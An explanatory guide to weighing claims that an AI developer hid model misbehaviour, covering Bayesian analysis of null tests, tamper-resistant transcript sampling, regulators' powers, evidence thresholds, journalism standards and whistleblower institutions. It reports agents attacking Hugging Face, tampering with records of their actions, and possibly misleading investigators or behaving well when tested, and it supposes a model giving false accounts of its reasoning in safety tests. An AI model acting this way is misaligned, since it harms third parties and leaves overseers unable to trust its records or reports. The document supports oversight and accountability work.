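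An outsider with good prompts may therefore do better than the unsuccessful team in the 2025 game. But the agent's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. It found behaviours learned from documents more easily than those learned from examples, and extra training against confessing made behaviours harder to find. In a real case, an outsider wouldn't know how the model had been trained.

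### Why finding nothing proves little

Suppose that an outside test detects a real behaviour 30% of the time and wrongly reports one 2% of the time. The two possible results have very different weights:

| Result | If the behaviour is real | If it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test finds the behaviour | 30% | 2% | 15 | 62.5% |
| The test finds nothing | 70% | 98% | 0.71 | 7.4% |

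A company that announces "independent researchers found no evidence" after such a test has reduced the probability by less than three percentage points.

Repeating the test helps only if each attempt has a fresh chance of success. If five attempts are independent and all find nothing, the ratio is 0.71⁵, or about 0.19, and the probability falls from 10% to 2%. But some models may recognise that somebody is testing them and behave well. Suppose that half of the real behaviours are invisible to this test for such a reason, and that the test finds the other half 60% of the time, which still makes 30% overall. Then:

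- the chance of five null results if the behaviour is real: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁵ = 0.505
- the chance if it isn't: 0.98⁵ = 0.904
- likelihood ratio: 0.505 / 0.904 = 0.56

The probability falls only to 5.8%. A researcher who wants to learn more should change the method instead of repeating it.

A null result is even weaker evidence when the claim concerns an unreleased model and the researcher can only test a released one from the same developer. Suppose the released model has a 40% chance of showing the behaviour if the unreleased one does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The test then gives a positive result 13.2% of the time if the unreleased model shows the behaviour, and 7.6% of the time if it doesn't. A positive result multiplies the odds by 1.7 instead of 15, and a null result multiplies them by 0.94.

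In the running case, the assessor gave the alleged behaviour a 50% chance of being real before counting any particular evidence. A positive test on the released model would have raised that to 63%, and a null result would have lowered it to 48%.

### METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, jointly investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI in July and August 2026. They published one report, so their findings count as a single source. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood.

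Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the investigation and limited the dates it covered. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material came from 7 July or later. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models for their analysis, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

They agreed to answer seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, their collaboration, whether the agents had hidden their actions, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. OpenAI asked to include the last question, the only one whose answer might shift some responsibility from the models to the test.

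The agreement didn't cover whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had run its own investigation. Anyone assessing a claim of concealment would need to know all three. Of the four parts of such a claim, the investigators examined behaviour in detail but not what managers knew or whom they told.

The material they could read grew over three visits:

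| Visit | Transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | Who chose them, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | OpenAI, by searching for signs of the intrusion |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | As before |
| 15–16 August | 1,196, some of which they already had, for a total of about 1,300 | OpenAI, using a simple search similar to one that the investigators had proposed |

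They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

Several limits remained:

- **The main model.** The investigators couldn't put questions to the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted it, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
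- **The company's word.** OpenAI attested that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and that nothing critical happened in a gap in the records before 7 July. The investigators saw no sign of redaction but couldn't confirm everything the company told them.
- **Altered records.** In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had tampered with the record of what they did. The cases that the investigators found were small experiments, but better tampering would have been harder to spot.
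- **AI readers.** Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI agents did most of the reading. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and the company allowed 30 direct quotations in the public one. The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

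The investigators are unusually frank about their own interests. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators didn't want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They write that these concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI's conduct was some evidence of good faith within the agreed scope. When the investigators pointed out gaps, the company brought them back twice and gave them more data. That data helped reveal the tampering, and OpenAI let the investigators publish the finding even though it was embarrassing. Platformer points out that the company had no duty to make so much detail public.

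A reader shouldn't count OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* as separate confirmation. It says that the METR and Redwood assessment informed its analysis, and that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings. The METR and Redwood investigators didn't see the report before publication and didn't check its claims.

Hugging Face was a more independent source, because it had its own records of the break-in. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED. It also said it cut off the intruders on 13 July, which fits what the METR and Redwood investigators saw in the transcripts. When an incident has a victim, an assessor should ask the victim for logs early, because the developer can't edit them. However, those logs can't show what the developer knew.

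The investigation was also short by METR's own standards. The day before the investigators first went to OpenAI, METR had described what a full inquiry into such an incident would need. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators would also have to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. METR accepted that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

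The next investigators may find it harder to get candid answers. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact, says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, according to Forlini. OpenAI didn't link the dismissals to METR. Whoever is right, employees who have read about the dispute may hesitate to answer an outsider's questions. Investigators may also have less written reasoning from agents to read. The July investigation relied heavily on it, and Koch says OpenAI's own paper on its later model Astra describes the model as harder to monitor.

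### Drawing a sample that the company can't choose

The investigators' first set of transcripts shows how misleading a selected sample can be, even when nobody intends to mislead. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see what the search had missed, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages the agents had exchanged. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the investigators could trace only three of these to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI later repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25%. Wijk and colleagues put the true share at roughly 30%.

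They repeated the check on the final set, and this time found the exact action that had produced 93 of 100 random messages and the likely author of another six. If the set had covered only 95% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would have had at most one miss only about 4% of the time. The result supports their conclusion that the agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

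An investigator who can't read everything needs to know how many transcripts to draw. If a behaviour appears in a share p of the transcripts, the chance of seeing at least one case in n random transcripts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour present in 1% of them, and a 95% chance of seeing it:

*1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1*

The investigator needs 299 transcripts. The number grows quickly for rarer behaviours:

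| Share of transcripts with the behaviour | Random transcripts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures don't apply if the company picks the transcripts. If it removes every bad case, the chance of seeing the behaviour is zero, whether it hands over 299 transcripts or 10,000.

Suppose that in the running case the investigators draw 299 transcripts at random. If the behaviour is real, it appears in 1% of the log. As before, an honest model would seem to contradict itself in one transcript in 1,000, so even an innocent log has a 26% chance of producing at least one apparent case. The assessor also allowed a 44% chance that the behaviour is real even if the whole claim of concealment is false. Starting from 74%, or odds of 2.85:

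- at least one case: the chance is 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.44 × 0.95 + 0.56 × 0.26 = 0.56 if it is false, so the probability rises to 83%
- no cases: the chances are 0.05 and 0.44, so the probability falls to 25%

If the company had picked 299 clean transcripts, the probability would have stayed near 74%.

The investigators should also ask specifically for the insider's 12 transcripts. Reading them shows whether the insider described them accurately, and the random sample shows whether they are typical. If the log holds 12,000 transcripts and the insider's 12 are the only contradictory ones, investigators would have to draw about 2,650 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

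They can make the draw hard to manipulate in four steps:

1. The company lists every test run, and the investigators compare the total with a separate record, such as the bills for computing power.
2. The company supplies a cryptographic hash of each transcript before anyone chooses the sample.
3. The investigators pick transcripts using random numbers that the company couldn't have predicted.
4. They recalculate the hashes of the files they receive, and treat any missing or altered file as a finding.

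This procedure can't detect a transcript that somebody altered before step 2. To detect one, the investigators need backups or another set of records to trace, as Wijk and colleagues had with the agents' messages.

### Who can compel the evidence

METR and Redwood could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Two commentators quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Companies often argue that deeper inspection would expose their designs. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, answers that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

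Several public bodies can already demand evidence from AI developers:

| Body | What it can compel | Main limit | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, information and access to a general-purpose model for testing | The AI Act applies mainly to models offered in the EU | Had received an OpenAI incident report by September 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents, written answers and testimony | The inquiry must concern consumer protection or competition | Demanded information from OpenAI in 2023 and from seven chatbot companies in 2025 |
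| SEC | Documents and testimony | The inquiry must concern securities law | Monitors AI companies' disclosures; its investigations are private |
| Congress | Documents and testimony, through a committee's subpoena | Individual members can't issue subpoenas | Members sent OpenAI questions; it refused to answer two of them |
| California attorney general | Documents and answers by subpoena, and more after suing | State law, and the time a court takes | Subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 and sued in November |

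The EU AI Office has the powers best suited to investigating a claim about a model's behaviour. Under the AI Act, it can require a developer to provide documents. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to source code. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, which was after the Hugging Face attack.

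The Commission's first publicly known dealings with OpenAI over a runaway agent concerned a German website that OpenAI's agents had used. Fortune (2026) reports that on 7 September the Commission confirmed it had received an incident report about the website, but wouldn't say when. Fortune gives the deadline as 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe. The Act itself requires reporting "without undue delay", and the specific deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice. Without the date, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI could tell whether the company had reported on time.

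Congress gave the FTC and the SEC strong powers, but designed them for other purposes. The FTC could ask whether a developer deceived its customers about a model's safety, but in the running case customers never saw the state's summary, which was confidential. Both agencies investigate mostly in private, so they probably use these powers more often than the public record shows.

Congress has the widest scope, because a committee can investigate almost anything it might legislate on, but the majority party controls the committees. After the Hugging Face attack, two Democratic members of the House, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer, and he promised hearings if his party won the House in November. He and Casar couldn't issue a subpoena to compel an answer. The refusal is still some evidence that OpenAI had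 other incidents it didn't want to discuss, and reports of others did follow, but a cautious lawyer might have advised a company with no other incidents to refuse too.

California has gone furthest in public. Now that Bonta has sued, his office can use court discovery to demand documents and question OpenAI's managers under oath, and can ask a judge to enforce those demands if the company resists. Sworn questioning is particularly useful for establishing what managers knew and why they left something out. But discovery is slow, and OpenAI can challenge each demand.

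In the running case, the attorney general's office should begin by ordering the company to preserve the test log, the managers' messages, the test software and the model itself. A developer may have good safety reasons to shut down a model, as OpenAI did after the attack. If the developer keeps an encrypted copy, experts can repeat the tests later under supervision, but if it deletes the model, they can only read the transcripts.

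## Deciding what the evidence justifies and how to say it

Assessors often have to act before an investigation ends. In the running case, the company's refusal to open its full test log brought the probability that the claim is true to 84%, and the company hasn't yet answered the offer of a limited inspection. That leaves about a one in six chance that the claim is false. Whether an assessor can accept this depends on what they plan to do.

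### How probable a claim has to be

Let p be the probability that the claim is true, L the cost of acting on a false claim, and M the cost of failing to act on a true one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, because it is a mistake only if the claim is false. Not acting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is therefore better when:

*(1 − p)L < pM*

Adding pL to both sides gives L < p(L + M), so the assessor should act when:

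*p > L / (L + M)*

The assessor doesn't have to put a price on either mistake, only to judge how many times worse one is than the other.

| Action | L to M | Threshold | Running case at 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and preserve records | 1 to 19 | 5% | Justified |
| Take interim measures, such as pausing wider use of the model while somebody repeats the tests | 1 to 1 | 50% | Justified |
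| Publish a finding of misconduct | 19 to 1 | 95% | Not justified |

An innocent company would waste some storage and lawyers' time by preserving records, but if the records aren't preserved, the only proof could be lost. A false public finding could end two managers' careers, and a later correction might not restore them. M is also fairly low for a public finding, because an assessor who waits can still publish next month. If no better evidence is coming, waiting achieves nothing, so M rises and the threshold falls.

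Writing the rule with odds, as p/(1 − p) > L/M, shows how much evidence each action needs. Kaplow (2024) argues that tests based on likelihood ratios, which are more familiar in medicine than in law, can clarify a wide range of legal standards. The running case started at odds of 1/9. An interim measure needs odds of 1, so the evidence must have a combined likelihood ratio of 9. A public finding needs odds of 19, so the ratio must be 171. The email, the five employees and the company's refusal have a combined ratio of about 46, which is enough for an interim measure but not for a public finding. Even if the company also refused the limited inspection, the probability would reach only 92%, below the 95% that a public finding needs.

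With starting probabilities from 2.4% to 28%, the same evidence gives final probabilities from 53% to just under 95%. The first two actions are justified across this range and the third is not, so the assessor doesn't need to settle on an exact figure. The likelihood ratios could also be wrong, which is another reason not to publish a finding yet.

The assessor should apply the threshold to each statement separately. The alleged behaviour has a 44% chance of being real even if the whole claim is false, so its overall probability is 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.44, or about 91%. A mistaken statement about a model does less damage than a mistaken accusation against two people. If L is four times M for that statement, the threshold is 80%, so the assessor could justify publishing that the model probably gave false accounts of its reasoning.

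### Legal and editorial standards

Courts, legislators and newsrooms also require stronger evidence for more serious steps, though they rarely express it as a percentage.

| Standard | Where it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Using the anonymous internal channel under SB 53 | An honest belief |
| Reasonable cause to believe | Protection from retaliation in California | An honest belief with sensible grounds |
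| Balance of probabilities | Most civil cases | More likely than not |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Some civil questions, including an employer's defence in a retaliation case | Highly probable |
| Newsroom rules on anonymous sources | Publication | Usually at least two independent sources |

The difference between the first two standards could hurt an insider. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee who reports a danger in good faith, but without reasonable cause, has used the internal channel properly. But if the company identifies and punishes them, they have no retaliation claim under SB 53. An insider should therefore write down the grounds for their belief before reporting. Other laws set different standards. The institute explains that Illinois protects employees with a "good faith belief" in a substantial and specific danger, while US federal employees must "reasonably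 believe" that one exists.

Balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call preponderance of the evidence, is the default standard of proof in California's civil courts. It matches the 50% threshold because civil courts usually consider a mistake against either side equally bad.

California applies both this standard and the next one up within a single retaliation case. Under section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, an employee must first show, on the balance of probabilities, that a protected report contributed to their dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. If the three researchers OpenAI dismissed sued under this section, they would have to show that they had made a protected report before the company faced the higher standard.

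A 95% threshold for a public finding isn't excessive, even though lawyers sometimes translate "clear and convincing" as about 75%, which the running case would pass. A court decides after both sides have produced documents and questioned witnesses, while the assessor has rough estimates and hasn't seen the log.

News agencies focus on where the information came from. AP allows anonymous material only if it is information rather than opinion or speculation, is vital to the story and unavailable any other way, and comes from a reliable source in a position to know. A manager must approve its use, and AP routinely requires more than one independent source. Reuters' *Standards & Values* allows a story from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases, with special authorisation, when the source is trusted and has direct knowledge. Reuters also tells its journalists to try to disprove their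 own stories.

In the running case, if all five employees had heard the story from one person, an editor who counted them as independent sources would break AP's rule.

### When the alleged harm is catastrophic

If failing to act on a true claim would be 10,000 times as bad as acting on a false one, then acting is justified when the claim has more than about a 0.01% chance of being true, and almost any allegation meets that threshold.

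People who favour early action accept this result, arguing that nobody can reverse a disaster that kills thousands and that a developer shouldn't benefit from doubts it could resolve by opening its records. Some decision theorists reason similarly about criminal law. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) describes their view that a court may impose a preventive sanction when a future crime is probable enough, and that a utilitarian calculation determines how probable it must be. If the crime were terrible enough, this could justify restraining somebody who would probably never commit it.

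Opponents reply that anyone could then force action by alleging something terrible. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising him a larger and larger reward. An accuser can easily inflate an imagined death toll, and a company could stop a competitor's release with one anonymous email.

The objection is strongest against a fixed policy of acting on every such allegation. Suppose that halting a release over a false claim does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a true one does 5,000, so halting is justified if the claim has more than about a 0.02% chance of being true. If one claim in 1,000 is true, the chance is 0.1% and the policy is worthwhile. But once people learn that an allegation is enough to halt a release, more of them will invent one. If the number of claims rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and still only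 one is true, the chance falls to 0.01% and the policy does more harm than good. An official who sets such a policy has to allow for the false claims it will attract.

The dispute becomes easier to settle when the assessor considers particular measures. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a developer is hiding an unreleased model's ability to help make a biological weapon:

| Measure | L | M | Threshold | At 2% |
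|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the model and its records | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | Justified |
| Delay release for two weeks while experts test the model | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | Justified |
| Delete the model | 500 | 1,000 | 33% | Not justified |
| Publicly declare named managers guilty | 190 | 10 | 95% | Not justified |

Those who favour early action are right about the two reversible measures. A two-week delay is bearable even if the claim is false, and the tests may settle whether it is true. Their opponents are right to object to deleting the model, which would destroy valuable work and possibly the evidence. The size of the disaster hardly affects the case for publicly blaming the managers, because M includes only the harm that a measure would prevent, and blaming them wouldn't stop anyone from misusing the model.

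A reversible measure can become irreversible if officials keep renewing it. Twenty-six delays of two weeks add up to a year, in which a small company could run out of money. The order should therefore have an end date, and officials should need new evidence to extend it. If release is due tomorrow and no official will act, a public warning may be the only way to prevent the harm, so M is large. The warning should describe the danger without declaring anyone guilty, and should leave out any detail that could help someone build a weapon.

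SB 53 combines the two positions by protecting risk staff who report dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but only if they have reasonable grounds. The Institute for Law & AI worries that the high bar will discourage honest employees, who may find it very difficult to estimate how much harm a new kind of risk could do.

### Asking the accused for a reply

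Before publishing, a reporter should put the allegations to the company and, separately, to the two managers, because the company may try to blame them. Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting in Britain, says that anyone a programme accuses of wrongdoing should normally get "an appropriate and timely opportunity to respond". Its *Guidance notes on Section Seven* (2021) say that the accused need enough information about the arguments and evidence to answer properly. These rules don't bind a Californian newspaper, but they are a sensible model.

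Ofcom doesn't set a number of days. In the running case, the company would have to find a log and talk to its managers, so three to five working days seems fair. One day might be enough for a question about a document the company has already published, and a few hours might be enough if people are in immediate danger. If the company asks for longer, the reporter should ask what it still has to check.

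The request could read:

> We intend to report that an unreleased model gave false accounts of its reasoning in safety tests, that managers knew this, and that the company left the finding out of a summary it sent to the Office of Emergency Services. Is any of this wrong? If the summary includes the finding, where does it appear? If it doesn't, who decided to leave it out, and why?

This gives the company something specific to deny and doesn't mention the 12 transcripts, the meeting or the email. But the company can still infer that the source knew about both the tests and the summary. Before sending the request, the reporter should ask the insider how many people knew about both. If only three did, the reporter can start by asking the company neutral questions, such as what the summary covered. But the company must hear the whole allegation before the story appears. If the reporter can't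 put it to the company without exposing the insider, and the insider doesn't accept the risk, the reporter should leave that allegation out.

Ofcom distinguishes between not identifying a contributor and making sure that nobody can identify them. An article that only omits the insider's name does the first but not the second, because colleagues may recognise the insider from the details. Ofcom advises programme makers to explain the difference to contributors, who may not realise there is one.

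The attorney general's preservation order should come before any request for comment, because the request could prompt a guilty manager to delete records. If no official is involved, the insider's lawyer can send the company a letter demanding that it preserve evidence, although managers will then know that somebody has complained. The letter should cover a broad category, such as every safety test in a three-month period, because naming one log would show a dishonest manager which one to delete.

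A company can't stop a story by refusing to reply. Ofcom says a broadcaster can normally go ahead but should say that the company refused, and should include its reason if leaving that out would be unfair. If the company does reply, the reporter should include the substance of its answer but needn't quote it in full. The reporter shouldn't offer the company a draft to approve, a practice Reuters forbids.

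### Choosing the words

An assessor can use four labels, provided that each one always means the same thing.

| Label | When to use it | Model wording |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged | Somebody has made the claim, and no independent evidence yet supports any part of it | "An employee alleges that managers left a safety finding out of a report to the state. We have not confirmed this, and the company denies it." |
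| Corroborated in part | Independent evidence supports at least one part, and the assessor says which | "Two researchers who read the transcripts agree that the model gave false accounts of its reasoning. We have not established what managers knew." |
| Confirmed | Each part has strong evidence that doesn't depend on the accuser, and the whole claim passes 95% | "Company records show that two managers knew of the finding and decided to leave it out of the summary." |
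| Not supported | The assessor looked where the evidence should have been and found that it was missing or pointed the other way | "The summary reports the finding on page 9. The evidence does not support the allegation that the company left it out." |

The label "not supported" requires a search that would probably have found evidence if the claim were true. If a researcher has only run a weak outside test and found nothing, the claim is still "alleged".

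At 84%, the running case is "corroborated in part". A fair public statement would be: "Written evidence and several employees support the allegation that managers left the finding out, although the employees may have heard it from the same person. The company denies the allegation and has declined to let an independent researcher read the full test log. Nobody outside the company has confirmed how the model behaved." Before publishing this, the reporter should check that mentioning written evidence won't expose whoever supplied the email. The 84% figure should stay in the assessor's file, along with the range of 53% to 95%, rather than appear in a headline.

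Small word choices matter too. Reuters warns its journalists that "refute" means disprove, so "denied" is the right word when a company has only rejected an allegation. It also discourages "failed to comment", which suggests the company did something wrong, and forbids "sources" when there is only one.

### The Steele dossier

On 10 January 2017, BuzzFeed News published 35 pages of memos alleging that Russia had compromising material on President-elect Donald Trump. Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, had written them for a research firm paid by Trump's political opponents. Poynter (2017) notes that the memos had been circulating since at least October, and that BuzzFeed and CNN both said the memos' claims were unverified. Earlier that day, CNN had reported that intelligence chiefs had briefed Trump and President Obama on the allegations, but it left out the details.

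BuzzFeed said it was publishing the dossier "so that Americans can make up their own minds" (Fortune, 2017). Over the following days, its editor, Ben Smith, said that when the public hears a "blanket claim" that Russia has compromised Trump, it is important to share the details (CNNMoney, *BuzzFeed editor*). He also argued that this was a real document "really being circulated", and that editors could no longer act as gatekeepers (Ponsford, *You just published fake news*). A year later, he said that other news organisations hadn't trusted readers to weigh the claims (KVNF, *Top BuzzFeed Editor On Unverified Dossier*, 2018).

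Dean Baquet, then executive editor of the New York Times, and other editors said they would never publish unverified allegations of that kind. The Week's *BuzzFeed editor Ben Smith defends decision to publish Trump Russia file* reports that Chuck Todd of NBC asked Smith whether he had a responsibility not to spread false information. A later commentary, emptywheel's *Ben Smith Still Doesn’t Understand He Peddled Likely Russian Disinformation*, argues that Smith probably helped spread a foreign government's lies. That is a commentator's opinion, but a publisher who can't check a document can't rule out that somebody planted it.

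Smith's best argument is that details let people disprove a false claim. Trump's lawyer, Michael Cohen, could immediately deny a specific allegation that he had met Russians in Prague, and Robert Mueller's investigation later found that he had never been there. But ordinary readers couldn't check what had happened in Prague or Moscow, so they had little basis for their own judgement. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that Steele's main source had told the FBI that Steele misstated or exaggerated some of the source's information. Much of the dossier came from this one source, which its 35 pages didn't make clear.

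Applying the threshold rule, BuzzFeed could have compromised by publishing a summary that left out the names of private individuals, labelled each claim "alleged" and listed what its own reporters had tried to check. CNN had confirmed that officials took the memos seriously enough to brief two presidents, and readers had a strong interest in knowing that. Publishing the names added little to this and could do those individuals lasting harm.

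CJR's *BuzzFeed vindicated over Steele dossier* (2018) covers BuzzFeed's court victory over a technology executive named in the dossier, who had sued for defamation. The judge ruled that the law protected BuzzFeed because it was reporting on a document that officials were already acting on. The judge didn't decide whether the allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't vindicate the dossier itself.

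### Correcting mistakes

BuzzFeed apologised to the executive and removed his name from the document, but only after he had sued. An assessor can act faster by planning for corrections before publishing anything. Reuters promises to correct errors "promptly, clearly and comprehensively", and tells staff to acknowledge at once any complaint that they can't investigate immediately. A procedure for claims of concealment could have five steps:

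1. On the day of publication, list every factual statement and the evidence behind it.
2. When a complaint or new evidence arrives, give it to somebody who didn't work on the original assessment.
3. Recalculate the probability without any evidence that has failed, and check what else depended on it.
4. Correct the original and add a dated note saying what was wrong, what the evidence now supports and which parts still stand. Give the correction as much prominence as the mistake had.
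5. Tell every other assessor who relied on the statement, and ask news outlets that repeated it to correct their versions.

Suppose investigators discover that the email in the running case is a forgery. Removing its likelihood ratio of 4 lowers the probability from 84% to 56%. If the five employees believed the story only because they had seen the email, removing their ratio of 6.4 as well lowers it to 17%. An editor who removed the email without asking the employees whether they had relied on it would therefore leave most of the error uncorrected. At 17%, the interim measures would no longer be justified, and the label would change from "corroborated in part" to "alleged".

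The same procedure applies when an assessor has wrongly cleared a company. If the full log later shows that a claim marked "not supported" was true, the accuser deserves a correction as prominent as the one a wrongly accused company would receive. In either case, the note explaining the mistake must not reveal a source the original article protected.

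## Institutions proposed for assessing such claims

In the running case, nobody outside the company could read the test log without its consent or a legal order, and the insider risked exposure by telling anyone about it. Reformers have proposed several institutions to make such claims safer to raise or easier to check, and a few already operate on a small scale.

### Advice before a report

Third Opinion is a service for insiders who are unsure whether what they have found is serious, as the insider in this case may have been when they first read the 12 transcripts. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, insiders send a question containing no confidential information through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Staff help to reword the question and look for independent experts, who must accept confidentiality terms before they see it. Answers can take weeks, and insiders have to log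 back in to read them because the service keeps no email address. The service deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

The insider might ask, "If a model's explanations contradict its written reasoning in tests, when should a developer tell a regulator?" AIWI's staff would learn the question and the type of organisation involved, while the experts would see only the reworded question. The company would learn nothing unless somebody recognised its tests from the wording. The company's security staff could pose as a worried employee, but they would learn little beyond the experts' opinions.

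The main objection is that experts who haven't seen the transcripts can't tell whether the claim is true. AIWI doesn't guarantee an expert or a correct answer. But an insider may drop a weak claim after learning that such contradictions are common and harmless. If the expert finds them alarming, the insider has better grounds for the "reasonable cause to believe" that SB 53 requires for protection, and should save a private copy of the answer before AIWI deletes it. Lawyers and journalists can also use the service.

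In 2024, the law professor Kevin Frazier proposed a safety hotline that AI workers could call informally for quicker advice. A caller might get an answer the same day, though probably from someone who knew less about the particular kind of test. The hotline would need to avoid keeping callers' phone numbers, because a court could order it to hand them over.

The "Right to Warn" letter, published by current and former AI company employees in June 2024, asked AI companies to set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. If the company in the running case had agreed to this, the insider could have shown the independent organisation the actual transcripts. Its experts could have read them within days, but would still have needed the company's help to see the rest of the log.

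Such an organisation could easily depend on the companies it is supposed to assess, especially if one of them chose its directors and paid its bills. A compulsory levy on all large developers would stop any one of them from withdrawing its money. The developers would still share some interests, such as keeping reports rare, so the organisation should publish how many reports it receives and what it does with them. It would also hold several rivals' trade secrets, and could limit the damage from a leak by accepting only the documents it needs and having experts read them on its premises.

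### Information escrow

An insider may be willing to report only if somebody else does. An information escrow is a third party that holds a report and releases it only when a condition is met, such as the arrival of a second matching report. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed using one for allegations of sexual harassment, and thought it could also help corporate whistleblowers. Victims can make an accusation without being the first to do so publicly. They also don't know whether an earlier report exists, so they can't copy its details. If two reports describe the same unusual behaviour, the match is therefore better evidence than two similar newspaper interviews.

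Psst, a non-profit group, runs an escrow for workers in technology companies and government. Suppose the insider deposits an account of the transcripts and the draft summary, tagged with the company, the department and the type of concern. Psst says its lawyers compare such tags by hand. If the insider's colleague also makes a deposit, a lawyer decrypts both, checks that they match and contacts each person separately. Neither learns who the other is, and the company learns nothing until they decide to go further. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* explains that people with similar complaints can then approach a journalist, a member of Congress or a regulator as a group.

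The second deposit may never come. Suppose that four other employees know about the omission and each has an independent 20% chance of making a deposit:

- at least one of the four does so: 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%
- at least two do so, if the escrow requires three reports in all: 18%

If only one other employee knows, the chance of a match is 20%, and an escrow that requires three reports can never release anything. Ayres and Unkovic accept that some deposits would never be released, and that an escrow might attract people who would otherwise have complained openly. They would let depositors go ahead alone at any time. In the running case, Psst's lawyer and the insider could agree to reconsider going to the attorney general on a set date before the next summary is due.

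Psst's early results are better evidence for its legal help than for its matching. GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* reports that the group received about 100 requests for support in its first year, that 55 employees used a trial version of its digital safe, and that it had found at least one match. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer straight away. Psst advised Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, and helped him find a lawyer for his lawsuit against Meta.

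A match can also be misleading. The insider in the running case learned about the managers' discussion from the colleague, so if both describe it, both accounts come from the same source. Psst's lawyers would have to ask each of them how they knew. A manager looking for a leak could also make a false deposit and wait for a lawyer to call, which would reveal that somebody else had complained. Psst could make such a call less revealing by also contacting some people at random when there is no match.

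Checking that someone works at the company would keep out strangers, though it wouldn't stop this manager. *Identity verification and collective safety with Psst*, from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, describes prototypes the lab built for this purpose. One confirms that a person's LinkedIn account lists a verified work address, without collecting their name. Another checks the DKIM signature on a harmless message, such as a grocery list, that the person sends from their work email. That message leaves a record on the employer's mail server, so the LinkedIn check is safer for somebody whose employer is looking for leaks.

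The lab also built a prototype that splits each encrypted report into fragments stored on separate servers. The servers release the fragments only when enough reports carry the same company and issue tags, so no single administrator can read a report early. However, two people could tag unrelated complaints "AI safety" and trigger a release that neither expected. Psst's co-founder Jennifer Gibson told TIME that she would like secure language models to do the matching, so that a lawyer reads a report only after a match.

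### A whistleblower office with rewards

Beri and Baker propose a single office for the whole AI industry that would receive tips, investigate them and pay for the useful ones. An insider could stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer or an online platform. The office would also advise people who weren't sure they had reasonable cause. Officials could grant special visas to foreign whistleblowers, who might otherwise have to leave the country if they lost their jobs. Beri and Baker warn that other whistleblower programmes have started slowly, possibly because few people had heard of them, and suggest compulsory staff training to publicise this one.

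In the running case, the insider's lawyer could give the same leads to the office as to the attorney general, and the office could demand the log if it had its own legal powers. The insider would receive money only if the case ended in a penalty.

Beri and Baker suggest paying an insider who reports a violation 10% to 30% of the penalty, as the SEC does. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so the insider might get between $100,000 and $300,000, which could be much less than the value of the shares they would risk losing. A law with larger fines would increase the reward. At the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide revenue, a company with revenue of $20 billion would pay $600 million, and even a 10% reward would be $60 million.

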